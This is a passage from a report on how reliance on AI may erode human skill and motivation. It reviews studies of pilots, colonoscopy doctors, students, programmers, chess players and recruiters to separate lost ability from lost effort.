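The same reward distinguished "cannot" from "will not" among American pupils. Those whom the researchers expected to score far below the national average attempted more questions when they had money at stake, but got few more right. They seem to have been willing to try but unable to answer. Pupils nearer the average gained most, because they could answer the questions but had not been bothering to.

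The researchers say the American pupils lacked intrinsic motivation. In this report's terms, those who improved mainly lacked an incentive, because 25 dollars was enough to make them try. The Shanghai pupils tried without pay, though not necessarily because they found the questions interesting. The researchers suggest that many East Asian pupils see doing well as an obligation to themselves, their families and society. If machines took over the work, effort based on obligation might change differently from effort based on interest.

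The experiment involved no AI, and it compared two societies at one time, so it doesn't show that either had lost anything. But it matters for tracking enfeeblement through national test scores. If scores fall as pupils take up AI, the pupils may have learnt less, or they may see less point in a test that an assistant could finish in seconds. A country could find out by paying a random sample of pupils in every round of testing. If the paid pupils' scores held steady while everyone else's fell, the decline would be in effort. The same method would help explain why people in the trials by Liu and colleagues gave up on more problems after losing their AI assistant.

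### People who act only when someone prompts them

Using rewards or observers to tell "cannot" from "will not" relies on people responding to a good reason. Some neurological patients do not, even though their abilities are largely intact. *Fronto-Subcortical Circuits for Cognition and Motivation* describes a syndrome called auto-activation deficit, or loss of psychic self-activation. Patients hardly move or speak of their own accord, lose interest in things they used to enjoy and report that their minds are empty. The usual cause is damage to the basal ganglia on both sides of the brain. These deep structures work with the frontal lobes to produce motivated behaviour. Many patients also have trouble with planning and control, but some have no cognitive impairment at all.

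Left alone, these patients may stay in the same position all day without speaking, but when someone prompts them, they become active for a while before lapsing again. *Exploration Deficits Under Ecological Conditions as a Marker of Apathy* notes this sharp contrast.

Not all such patients have stopped wanting things. *Neurobehavioral Initiation and Motivation Problems After Acquired Brain Injury* describes people with a related condition, adynamia, who talk about their goals and plans and often know exactly what they want to do, but lack the drive to begin. Clinicians have observed that people with this kind of difficulty can act when someone tells them to. So motivation has at least two parts, valuing an outcome and starting to act on it, and they can fail separately. A reward adds to the value of the outcome, but may not help a person who cannot start.

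Tests of maximum performance can miss this problem because the examiner tells people to begin, which supplies the impetus to start that these patients lack. A patient who would start nothing all day might do well on the test, and the examiner would conclude that little was wrong. The cognitive measures that Critch and Krueger proposed as a safeguard have the same weakness.

Researchers have to leave people alone to detect that kind of loss. *Exploration Deficits Under Ecological Conditions as a Marker of Apathy* describes such a test in patients with a form of frontotemporal dementia, which often causes apathy. The researchers furnished a room with each patient's favourite food, drinks, magazines and music and watched whether the patient explored it. These favourites did not prompt the patients to explore as much as one might have expected. A comparable test for heavy users of AI would give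 them free time, materials and a worthwhile problem, with no instructions and no assistant, and record who started working on the problem.

These patients show that a person can keep the ability to act but lose nearly all readiness to use it, so the second loss can occur without the first. They have brain damage, however, and nothing in their cases suggests that using AI could cause the same condition.

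### Reading four scores together

A single low score doesn't show whether a person cannot do the task or will not. A single comparison between paid and unpaid performance doesn't show this either, because most people do better when they have more reason to, and did long before AI. To see what has changed, a tester needs four scores: with and without a reward, both before and after years of AI use. The table gives invented scores out of 100 for four groups of workers. All four groups start with the same scores, and everyone takes the test without AI.

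| Group | Before, no reward | Before, reward | After, no reward | After, reward | What the group has probably lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 80 | 40 | 80 | Incentive |
| B | 70 | 80 | 40 | 50 | Capacity or drive |
| C | 70 | 80 | 40 | 65 | Some incentive, and some capacity or drive |
| D | 70 | 80 | 70 | 70 | Capacity, hidden by greater everyday effort |

Without a reward, groups A, B and C all fall from 70 to 40, and an employer who looked only at that score would treat them alike. The reward brings group A back to 80. These workers have kept their ability but lost their motivation, so sending them on a training course would waste money.

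Group D seems unimpaired on an ordinary day, but its best score has dropped by ten points. Its members now need full effort to reach a level they used to reach with less. An employer would discover this only in a crisis that required better performance.

Group B is difficult to interpret because its members do badly even for a reward, which could mean that they have lost the skill or that the reward does not motivate them. The tester has to look at how they took the test. If they attempted nearly every question and got most of them wrong, as the weakest American pupils tended to, they have probably lost the skill. If they left half the questions blank but answered the rest correctly, they are more likely to have lost motivation. Blank answers are not conclusive, because people also skip questions that they cannot answer or wrongly believe they cannot. A better check is to sit beside them,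 present one question at a time and encourage them to keep going. If their score then rises towards 80, they still have the skill but have lost either the readiness to use it unprompted or the confidence to try.

Real results would be harder to interpret. A worker who ignores a reward of 25 dollars might respond to a thousand. The group tested at the end must also resemble the group tested at the start, which becomes difficult over a decade as people retire. Young people who have used AI since childhood have no "before" score. They can only be compared with earlier generations at the same age, who differed in many other ways.

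The tests also have to be short, because people can't sustain their best effort for long. Short tests are poor measures of persistence. A worker might concentrate for an hour when money is at stake but be unable to stick with six months of retraining. His high score would be accurate, but it would be weak evidence of whether he could regain a lost skill.

A short-term reward also cannot make up for years of missed practice. Suppose an engineer skips black-start drills for ten years because nobody pays her to attend. A test in the first year would put her in group A, because she has lost only the incentive. By the tenth year she has forgotten the procedure, so when her employer offers a large bonus for a successful restart, she tries as hard as she can and fails, which puts her in group B. That result is correct about what she can do today but misleading about the cause, because steady pay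 for drills would have kept her competent.

Her case also shows that the conditional analysis doesn't specify how long S has to try. The engineer would fail if she tried to restart the grid tonight, but she may well succeed after a year of practice. A hospital in a blackout needs to know whether she can do it tonight. If a government is deciding whether its engineers can ever do without AI, it needs to know what they could do after a year of practice, and it can find out only by paying some of them to practise that long.

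## How abilities are lost when machines do the work

The engineer who skipped her black-start drills for ten years lost her skill through disuse. Her younger colleagues never learnt the procedure, and if the older staff retire before they pass it on, the company loses it altogether. All three kinds of loss leave nobody able to restore the power, but each affects different abilities first.

People who make little effort while a machine does the work get less practice, which is one cause of lost ability. Low effort on a later test can be mistaken for lost ability, so a study can separate the two only if its participants were really trying during the test.

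### What airline pilots forget

Automation was reducing pilots' practice long before the current wave of AI. In 1971 Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained a group of pilots to proficiency, kept them from flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots could still read their instruments and handle the controls, but they had become much worse at recalling procedures, tracking which steps they had completed, doing mental arithmetic and recognising abnormal situations.

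In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested whether the same thing happens to pilots who fly constantly but mostly supervise the automation. They put 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, in a NASA simulator for about five hours each. The pilots flew with the usual automation and then with parts of it switched off. A copilot working with the researchers did routine jobs but gave no advice.

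The 16 pilots still flew well by hand, although only two said they ever practised with all the flying aids off. When the group had to fly an arrival without those aids, they strayed off course once in 48 opportunities and missed an assigned altitude five times in 48.

The pilots did worse at navigation. A flight computer normally follows the route, and without it they had to use radio beacons, which none of them still practised with. Fifteen of the 16 could tune a beacon correctly, so they remembered how the equipment worked, but they had trouble working out where the aircraft was and what had to happen next. Seven misjudged the point at which a pilot must give up an attempted landing, six then flew the wrong heading, and only one completed the exercise without an error.

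The researchers also disabled the cockpit's warning messages and introduced faults. The pilots almost always said aloud that something was wrong, but they were worse at finding out what. Five never checked a faulty altimeter against the other altimeters, and all five drifted from their assigned altitude. When the researchers made every airspeed reading wrong, 15 of the 16 pilots flew on until the stall warning went off, and half of them set it off four times or more.

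Inattention could explain part of this. About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). Casner and colleagues take this to mean that pilots who stop following what the computer does gradually lose the skill. But inattention during the test itself could also have caused the errors. Four pilots read an altitude off the chart, said it aloud and then failed to descend to it, which looks more like a lapse of attention than a lack of knowledge.

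Inattention is a less likely explanation for the stall warnings, because the warning physically shakes the control column. The pilots who set it off most often were those whose minds had wandered most across the whole session (a correlation of 0.76), which suggests that mind-wandering was a long-standing habit. So the airspeed test probably measured ability, while the navigation test measured a mix of ability and attention. Neither test can show how much ability the pilots had lost, because nobody had tested them years earlier, and some may never have been good at diagnosing faults. More training may not help, since pilots who had practised with puzzling instrument readings in refresher courses did no better. Casner and colleagues suspect that pilots rehearse only a few familiar failures in these courses.

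### Why the colonoscopy result may not be lost skill

The best-known evidence that AI erodes an expert's skill comes from a study of colonoscopies. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) looked back at 1,443 examinations that 19 doctors at four Polish centres had done without AI, 795 in the three months or so before the centres introduced a system that marks suspicious growths on the screen and 648 in the three months after. Once a centre had the system, whether it was on for an examination depended on the date. The share of examinations in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Given the sample size, the true fall could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

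Disuse is a poor explanation for this. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years of experience. They also kept working unaided, doing almost half of their examinations in the later period without AI. If pilots' well-practised skills of eye and hand can last four months without any flying, doctors' skills should last through three months of part-time help.

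The doctors also seem to have kept much of their skill. They still found an average of about 0.06 advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, per examination. These growths are rare enough that a small decline could go unnoticed, but the doctors seem to have missed mainly less serious ones, as people might if they were looking less carefully.

Budzyń and colleagues lean towards attention and motivation as the explanation. They assume that over-reliance is to blame, though they didn't measure it. They cite one experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when AI was helping, and another in which doctors reading mammograms detected less when they expected AI support. Budzyń and Romańczyk told GI & Hepatology News that the drop "points to a genuine change in behavior". In their paper, Budzyń and colleagues also call it a detrimental effect on "capability", a stronger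 conclusion than their data allow.

Other doctors offered similar explanations in letters to the journal. Levartovsky and Kopylov argued that doctors who use AI start to wait for its markings instead of searching for polyps. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) called the change "skill reallocation". They argue that when a tool reliably does part of a job, clinicians practise that part less and focus more on other parts, such as checking that they have seen the whole lining of the bowel. They think this is harmless as long as hospitals schedule regular work with the AI off and separately track performance with and without it.

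The fall may also be due more to a change in the patients than in the doctors. Patients in the later period were slightly younger, which lowers the chance of finding an adenoma, but more of them were men, which raises it. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they could not adjust fully for why patients had come, because the reason was not recorded for more than a third of them. The two centres with the highest detection rates at the start also saw the largest falls. Unusually high rates tend to be followed by more ordinary ones, and the researchers accept that this may have contributed.

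The number of diagnostic colonoscopies also rose, from 795 to 1,382, mainly because Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022 and the centres used the free capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. Budzyń and colleagues list this increase as a possible confounder. Busier doctors may have hurried, but they were also doing fewer screening examinations, so their total workload may have risen much less than these figures suggest. Nobody can tell whether they hurried, because the records did not include withdrawal time, which is roughly how long a doctor spends looking.

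Another result in the paper is hard to explain by lost skill alone. Even with AI, doctors in the later period found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than before AI was introduced. The difference was not statistically significant, but a pooled analysis of 20 trials had found that AI raises the detection rate by about 8 percentage points. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that such trials may have exaggerated the benefit because the doctors in them had already become worse at working without AI. The patients examined in early 2022 may also have had fewer adenomas.

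The study therefore does not isolate capacity, and it leaves some doubt about whether AI caused the fall. In their reply to the letters, the researchers described the study as hypothesis-generating and called for trials to test whether the effect is real.

### Students who practise with the answers at hand

When someone arrives with chest pain, a doctor has to think of several possible causes before settling on one. Experienced doctors already have this skill and could lose it, but trainees still have to learn it. BMJ's *Don't let AI steal your first thought* (2026) warns that if AI always draws up the first list of causes, trainees never practise making one. They learn to compare and supervise, but may never fully develop the ability to build an explanation from nothing.

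Ke and colleagues wrote about never-skilling in *Nature Medicine* in 2026. The medical journal JMIR reports that they expect it to arise through three processes. In one, which they call competency acquisition failure, AI supplies the answers and students skip the effort that would have taught them. According to *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, Ke and colleagues also draw on a finding that guidance that helps beginners can hinder people who already have a mental framework for the problem. They therefore see the main danger early in training. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* adds that a senior clinician facing an unfamiliar illness is in some respects a beginner again. It also distinguishes never-skilling from mis-skilling, in which people absorb the AI's mistakes.

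Monnerat's *AI in Medical Training and the Risk of Never-Skilling in Clinical Education* describes the article by Ke and colleagues, who did not run an experiment, as a risk model and research agenda. It notes that direct causal evidence from clinical trainees is still lacking. The best experiments so far have studied schoolchildren and programmers.

*Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, *PNAS*, 2025) reports a trial with nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school in the autumn of 2023. In each of four 90-minute mathematics sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the pupils worked through practice problems and then sat an exam without books or laptops. Every exam problem closely resembled one of the practice problems. The researchers assigned whole classes to practise in one of three ways: with textbooks and notes only, with a chatbot called GPT Base that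 worked much like ChatGPT, or with a more restricted chatbot called GPT Tutor. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time.

| | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes only | 28% | 32% |
| GPT Base | 42% | 27% |
| GPT Tutor | 65% | 32% |

GPT Base raised practice scores by almost half but lowered exam scores by about a sixth. The pupils who used it did not think they had learnt less. GPT Tutor more than doubled practice scores, and its guardrails removed nearly all of the harm to exam scores. Pupils who used it scored level with those who had only books in the exam, but thought they had done significantly better.

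The tutor's instructions included the correct solution to each problem and common mistakes, so it rarely misled pupils. They also told it to give hints without revealing the answer. When the researchers repeatedly asked GPT Base for answers, it was right only 51% of the time. Pupils who used it might have done badly in the exam because they had learnt its errors, or because they had relied on it instead of thinking for themselves. Bastani and colleagues compared exam problems whose practice versions GPT Base usually got wrong with those it usually got right, and also looked at how pupils used the tool. They concluded that dependence was the main cause. The most common message pupils sent to GPT Base was "What is the answer?" Newer models make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics, so copying from them is safer and probably more tempting.

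This trial separates loss of ability from loss of motivation better than the colonoscopy study does. Exam marks counted towards pupils' final grades, so all three groups had the same reason to try. Those who had used GPT Base did not feel that they were doing worse, so they are less likely to have become discouraged, though some may still have given up sooner without the chatbot. If most were trying in the exam, it was during practice that they made too little effort. Marks counted then too, and copying an answer earned the same marks as working it out. But the exam came immediately after the practice and covered a single topic, so the five-point deficit shows that pupils learnt less in that session, but does not show that a generation would be unable to do mathematics.

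Such harm is not inevitable. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) studied 334 university students preparing for an exam with a reward for doing well. The students were randomly given a textbook alone, a textbook with an AI tutor they could use freely, or a textbook with an AI tutor they could use only after reading by themselves. AI tutoring improved their learning and did not make them read less carefully.

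### Programmers learning a new tool

Adults at work usually have less reason to learn than pupils before an exam, because their employer wants the task finished. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied 52 programmers, more than half of whom had at least seven years' experience. All were new to Trio, a package of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with it. Half could use a chat assistant that could write the full solution, while the others had only instructions and web search. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

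The programmers who had used AI were not significantly faster, and they scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, a gap of about 15 percentage points. (Shen and Tamkin give the gap as 17%, and Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, gives the averages as 50% with AI and 67% without.) The gap was widest on debugging, which means finding out why code fails, and narrowest on reading code. Both groups had read plenty of code during the tasks, but the typical programmer without AI had to resolve three errors, compared with one for the typical programmer with AI. Debugging is also the skill people most need when they supervise code written by a machine.

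Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI users by how they had worked.

| How they used the AI | People | Quiz score | Minutes taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Got code from it, then asked questions until they understood | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 |
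| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Began with questions and ended up delegating | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Kept asking it to check or fix their code | 4 | 24% | 31 |

People who asked the AI only about concepts did roughly as well as those without AI, and took no longer. But these groups were tiny, and the programmers chose their own methods, so the more curious or capable ones may have chosen to ask about concepts. Extra work alone did not seem to help, since people who typed out the AI's code by hand scored no better than those who pasted it.

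Low effort clearly contributed to this result. The programmers received a flat 150 dollars and were told to finish as fast as they could, and Shen and Tamkin acknowledge that the programmers had less incentive to learn Trio than if their jobs had depended on it. Some AI users said afterwards that they had felt "lazy" during the tasks or wished they had paid more attention. Low effort at that stage leads to a real gap in knowledge. But the flat fee also covered the quiz, and the study does not rule out that AI users tried less there too. A bonus for correct quiz answers, like the money in the American and Shanghai schools, would have helped to show whether they did. The scores still suggest a real difference in knowledge, because the gap was largest on the skill that AI users had practised least.

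In an early trial run of Shen and Tamkin's study, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did after explicit warnings. Shen and Tamkin had to recruit through another platform and check the screen recordings. A school or employer that tests unaided skill less strictly could easily end up measuring what people can do with AI.

Later experiments address some of these problems. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026), programmers do not know beforehand whether they will write a piece of code themselves or have AI write it, so they cannot decide to read the task less carefully when AI will do the writing. The researchers then test the programmers' understanding of their own code, the AI's code and code they have never seen. *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using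 Metacognitive Scripts* (2026) comes closer to a real breakdown. Novices build a working program, some of them with an AI that makes them explain each piece of code before they can add it. The experimenter then switches off the AI, breaks the program and gives them 30 minutes to repair it.

All these experiments last hours or weeks, but people learn a profession over years. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be larger with agents, AI systems that carry out whole tasks by themselves, because a programmer using a chat assistant at least has to work out what to ask. Others worry that the loss will go unnoticed. *AI In Dental Education* describes students who pass through training with good marks because AI has repeatedly done the reasoning for them, and it blames the students less than the programmes that let them advance.

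### When nobody is left to teach

Suppose ten of a grid company's thirty engineers can do a black start and two of those ten retire each year. If recruits never learn the procedure, nobody will be able to do it after five years. A drill in the fourth year, with the two remaining experts in charge, might still go perfectly.

Early signs of lost ability are more likely to appear in everyday conversation than in test scores. *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) interviewed junior software developers about how they learn. In 12 of 13 accounts, they no longer asked senior colleagues about implementation, syntax or choice of library, because AI answers such questions. They still asked about project conventions, business rules and the software's overall design. So routine teaching disappears first, while colleagues still pass on knowledge particular to the workplace, which a general AI system is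 less likely to have. Most of the developers also said that they learnt less deeply with AI than by reading and trial and error.

Losing the routine questions may not matter much if AI answers them well, but beginners also learn by working alongside experts. Matt Beane of the University of California, Santa Barbara, told Communications of the ACM that AI puts this at risk. Senior programmers can use it to work faster, while younger ones miss out on the collaboration that would train them. "Over time, we risk losing future knowledge and expertise," he said. In *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications for computerised interpretation*, an interview study, some doctors feared that doctors would stop interpreting electrocardiograms, the tracings of the heart's electrical activity, themselves and that juniors "born into that system" would lack certain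 skills.

This evidence consists of interviews and expert opinion, so it cannot show that any group has lost a capacity. It also leaves open whether people have lost motivation. Junior developers who stop asking questions may no longer need to, or may not care to know more than the AI tells them. Their seniors may be able to teach but have no reason to, if an AI system now does the simple jobs they used to give beginners. An employer could reverse this loss of incentive by paying for the teaching, provided it acted while the experts were still there.

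Medical schools still have teachers, but those teachers sometimes know less about the new tools than their students do. *Deskilling dilemma* points out that this complicates supervision and assessment, and lists the erosion of "collective expertise, teamwork, and training capacity" among the wider risks of relying on AI. A senior doctor who has never used a diagnostic system can still teach students to examine a patient without it, but the next generation of teachers may be unable to do so, even if they know the system well.

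## How effort falls when it stops paying

People give up much of their practice willingly. The Turkish pupils could have tried a problem before asking the chatbot for the answer, and the programmers could have written their own code. They made little effort just when it would have taught them something, though this may have been a sensible choice given what they stood to gain that day.

Psychologists often explain such choices with expectancy-value theory, which Jacquelynne Eccles and colleagues set out in 1983. Put simply, the theory is that people try when the value of success, multiplied by the chance of achieving it, outweighs the drawbacks of the effort, and when no alternative offers them more. Value includes enjoyment, usefulness and how much the task matters to a person's sense of who they are. The drawbacks include tiredness, frustration and losing time for other things.

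### A student with a free answer

Suppose a student has to hand in a small computer program. A working program is worth 60 points to her, what she learns by writing it is worth 30, and the enjoyment of writing it is worth 10. The effort of writing it, which takes an evening, subtracts 50 points. If she writes the program herself, she has an 80% chance of getting it to work. A free AI system has a 95% chance, and the effort of asking it subtracts only 2 points, but she learns nothing and does not enjoy it.

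| | Writing it herself | Asking AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success × value of a working program | 0.80 × 60 = 48 | 0.95 × 60 = 57 |
| Learning | 30 | 0 |
| Enjoyment | 10 | 0 |
| Cost | −50 | −2 |
| Total | 38 | 55 |

Before AI, she got 38 points for writing the program herself and nothing otherwise, so she wrote it. Now she can get 55 points by asking an AI to write it, so she stops practising. Her skill, her interest in programming and her goals are the same as before.

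The change can be sudden. If the AI system succeeded only 60% of the time, asking it would be worth 34 points and she would keep writing her own programs. At 70%, asking would be worth 40 points and she would stop. A modest improvement in the tool could therefore end a habit of many years, and her teacher might conclude that she had become lazy.

She has lost an incentive, so her effort should return when the payoffs change. If an exam without AI raised the value of learning from 30 points to 50, writing the program herself would be worth 58 points, and she would go back to doing it. She would also go back if her teacher had the class write its programs in a supervised room, because she would again be choosing between 38 points for writing the program and nothing.

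The numbers are invented, and students don't do this arithmetic before starting their homework, but they do seem to be making less effort. In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) analysed ten years of records of 3.2 million interactions on ALEKS, an online platform for learning mathematics. They concluded that generative AI had reduced both the time students spent on problems and the knowledge they built. However, researchers can't tell a student's reasons from the time spent on a problem, so they have to ask.

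### What students say about the alternative

Tran, Harper and Price (2026), in *Why Put in This Much Effort?*, interviewed 13 engineering students near the end of a compulsory programming course. The course allowed some uses of AI but did not let students have it write whole solutions. Ten of the students used outside tools such as ChatGPT. The interviewers asked about each part of expectancy-value theory in turn, first in general and then in relation to AI.

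| Part of the sum | What AI seemed to take away | What pointed the other way |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Six students felt their hours of work were less worthwhile | Five found it less frustrating to be stuck |
| Usefulness | Six doubted that homework was worth the time, and six that programming would keep its value | Seven still considered programming essential |
| Satisfaction | Eight felt they had accomplished less when they used AI | Three enjoyed some of their programming more |
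| Confidence | Five had confidence that seemed to depend on having AI | A few expected to do about as well without it |

Students most consistently said it was harder to justify spending hours on a bug that AI could find immediately, though the work itself was no harder than before. This also affected people who hardly used AI. One student who loved solving problems by trial and error felt awkward on hearing that someone else could have done the same work with a chatbot. Another found coding exciting but called it demoralising that AI needed only seconds.

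Other students' behaviour mattered too. One student knew that classmates were getting better grades for less work and asked, "why put in this much effort?" Another felt no pressure to use AI when an estimated 50% of the class did, but would have felt some at 90%. If many students reason like this, AI use in a class could rise slowly for a while and then jump suddenly.

Twelve of the 13 students said they valued learning through effort but also felt drawn to AI as a way to avoid that effort. Seven of them kept to limits they had set on their own use. One used AI only to check finished work, and another thought a student had gone too far if they could no longer reproduce the code without it. The other five used AI more than they thought was good for them. The thirteenth student programmed for fun but did the coursework only for the grade, with or without AI.

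Tran and colleagues think that the seven had better strategies, not stronger values. Experience may also have helped. Several of the seven had programmed before, while those who used AI most were largely beginners. A beginner is less likely to succeed alone and finds the work more tiring, so a beginner gains more from using the same AI system.

Interviews with thirteen people cannot show how common these experiences are. The participants volunteered for extra credit, knew that the study concerned AI, and watched a one-minute video of AI writing code before answering most of the questions. They all came from one course and gave one interview each, so their accounts also cannot establish that AI changed their motivation. The accounts are most useful for describing a conflict in which five of these students asked AI against their own judgement. The student in the worked example has no such conflict,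 because she prefers to ask AI, all things considered.

### Chess players who clicked anyway

Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani observed the same conflict in a 12-week experiment with chess clubs. According to Glessmer (2026), in *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)*, the 216 players had at least a year of training and could earn bonuses of up to 150 dollars. They practised against a chess engine set to their own level. *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, the project's web page, reports that all the players received an alert whenever a position contained an important opportunity, and feedback after they moved. The researchers also gave a randomly chosen group a button that revealed the best move.

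Poulidis reports in INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning* that players without the button improved by 64% and players with it by 30%. Use of the button rose from about five presses a game in the first week to about 11 by the last. Pressing it harmed learning in positions that were difficult but within the player's reach, and made little difference in trivial or hopeless ones. Glessmer adds that both groups improved more than club members who had never used the platform, so the button slowed learning but did not stop it.

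"Using the option won't win me games against humans later on," one player told the researchers, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine. Many felt that pressing the button took away their sense of accomplishment, and the group with the button played 24% fewer training games. The button reduced learning less among players who had spent more hours a week on chess before the study, but they still learnt less with it than without it, and being more skilled did not protect players from the loss.

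Some of the clicking may have been an ordinary response to rewards, since the platform's leaderboard ranked players partly on performance and the button helped them play better in training. But rewards do not easily explain why 40% of the players who had the button said they would choose no tips at all in future training, the most popular answer. Players who only weighed effort against reward would have no reason to want the button removed, because they could always ignore it. Glessmer interprets the answer as a sign that players expected to give in and click, though some may just have found the tips annoying.

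### What temptation adds to the sum

Fudenberg and Levine (2026), in *Taking the Easy Way Out*, add weakness of will to the calculation. In their economic model, a junior researcher chooses between a quick project that brings a reward now and a long project that brings a larger reward later. Turning down an immediate reward takes self-control, which is itself a burden. This burden grows with the square of the gap between the best immediate reward available and the immediate reward of the option the researcher chooses.

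Suppose she has a 50% chance of success at either project. Success is worth 1 on the quick project and 2 on the long one, after allowing for the wait. On average, the quick project is worth 0.5 and the long one is worth 1, but resisting the quick project subtracts 0.25 (0.5 squared) from the long one. That leaves 0.75, so she chooses the long project.

Then she gets access to an AI system that would succeed at the quick project 90% of the time. She cares enough about her future skill to refuse it, but she now has to resist an immediate reward of 0.9 instead of 0.5.

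| Project, done without AI | Worth when AI is unavailable | Worth when AI is available |
|---|---|---|
| Quick | 0.5 | 0.5 − 0.16 = 0.34 |
| Long | 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 | 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 |

She drops the long project for the quick one, even though she never uses the AI system. She also ends up worse off than before it arrived, which could not happen in the simple calculation. This could explain why AI demoralised students who hardly used it, but Fudenberg and Levine did not test their theory on anyone. Under other assumptions, AI encourages people in their model to build skills, because it changes how attractive it is to remain unskilled.

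Which remedies are likely to work also depends on whether people click for help out of temptation or because learning is worth too little to them. If learning is worth too little, a school can make it worth more, for example by holding exams without AI. The chess players already wanted to improve but still clicked, so delaying or limiting help might work better for them. Knowledge at Wharton suggests a 30-second wait before each hint or a fixed number of requests per session.

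Such limits can also do harm. In the experiment by Fischer and colleagues with a textbook and an AI tutor, students with free access to the tutor learnt more than those who had to read by themselves first, according to the blog post *How Unrestricted AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning*. The restricted students sent bursts of questions as soon as they got access, which seemed to interrupt their learning. The type of help probably matters, since a tutor that explains a text leaves the student something to think about, unlike a button that reveals the best move. Self-control mattered here too, as students less prone to procrastination and distraction were among those who gained most from the tutor.

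The chess players made too little effort even though they knew they had good reason to make more, which nearly meets the definition of lost drive. But they kept coming back to play for 12 weeks, and their resolve failed mainly when they could click a button for an easier option. Whether they had lost any drive depends on how they would have behaved without that button.

### Recruiters with better and worse AI

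People can also withdraw effort while they are supposed to be checking a machine's work. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, an economist, argues that this is more likely when the machine is good. Suppose a recruiter can always reach the right decision about a candidate by reading the application carefully, but the effort offsets a fifth of the decision's value. If a right decision is worth 1, careful reading is worth 0.8. If an AI system is right 75% of the time, accepting its advice without reading the application is worth 0.75, so the recruiter reads and is always right. If the system improves to 85%, accepting its advice is worth 0.85, so the recruiter stops reading and is wrong in 15% of cases, more often than with the less accurate system.

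In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a 2022 working paper, Dell'Acqua tested this idea on 181 professional recruiters. Each judged 44 job applications on the candidate's mathematical ability alone. Dell'Acqua built the applications from an international survey that tested adults' skills, so he knew the right answers. Recruiters earned their usual hourly rate plus up to 20 dollars for accuracy. He told those who had AI how often it was right and let them try it on eight applications before the 32 that counted.

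| AI system | Correct decisions | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 20 |
| Right 75% of the time | 75% | 30 |
| Right 85% of the time | 74% | 19 |
| Right more than 99% of the time | 85% | 19 |

Recruiters with the weaker system were one percentage point more accurate than those with the 85% system, a difference that could easily be chance. They also did better on a second measure that accounted for their confidence, but the evidence for a real effect was borderline. The difference in time was much clearer. Recruiters with the weaker system spent longer on each application, possibly because they thought its mistakes were worth looking for. Those with the 85% system spent about as long as recruiters with no AI, so there is little evidence that the better system made them put in less effort.

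People also adjust their effort to human partners. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, a study of inspectors working in pairs, cites earlier findings that people may work harder to make up for a poor partner and are more likely to make less effort when the partner is good.

Professionals do not always stop trying as soon as effort stops being useful. The recruiters with the nearly perfect system had almost nothing to gain by reading applications, yet they spent 19 seconds on each and overruled the AI in roughly one case in seven, nearly always wrongly. They had agreed to an hour's paid work, so saving time may have been worth little to them. They may also have felt that reading applications was their job.

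Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, instead concludes from the experiment that an employer who cared only about accuracy should have left the recruiters out, because the system that was 85% accurate alone scored only 74% with recruiters in charge. Collins also doubts that a repeat of the experiment would find the same difference in accuracy between the weaker and better systems, though he is more confident about the results for time and effort. HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*, a recent retrospective, calls the results "clear and striking" and still cites the 2022 working paper.

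### Looking without seeing

People can also try less hard in ways that measures of time and clicks don't show. In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) had 42 students search 320 pictures of circuit boards for scratches, cracks and bad soldering. The pictures were blurred except for a small square that moved with the mouse, which let the researchers record where each student looked and for how long. Half the students worked alone, while the others believed that a robot arm called Panda had already inspected each board and marked the defects in red.

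The robot, Panda, marked every defect in the first three-quarters of the session but missed five in the last quarter. Students who worked alone found an average of 4.2 of those five, compared with 3.3 for students who followed the robot. Yet both groups uncovered about nine-tenths of each picture, took about the same time, and gave similar ratings of their own effort and sense of responsibility.

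Cymek and colleagues suspect that students who followed the robot kept moving the mouse but looked less carefully at what it revealed. They link this to social loafing, the tendency to work less hard in a team than alone. The tendency is stronger when a partner is good and nobody can tell who contributed what. Expectancy-value theory would also predict the drop in attention, because a student working alone had 96 defects to find over the session, while a student checking after the robot had only five. Each careful look was therefore about 19 times less likely to find anything new.

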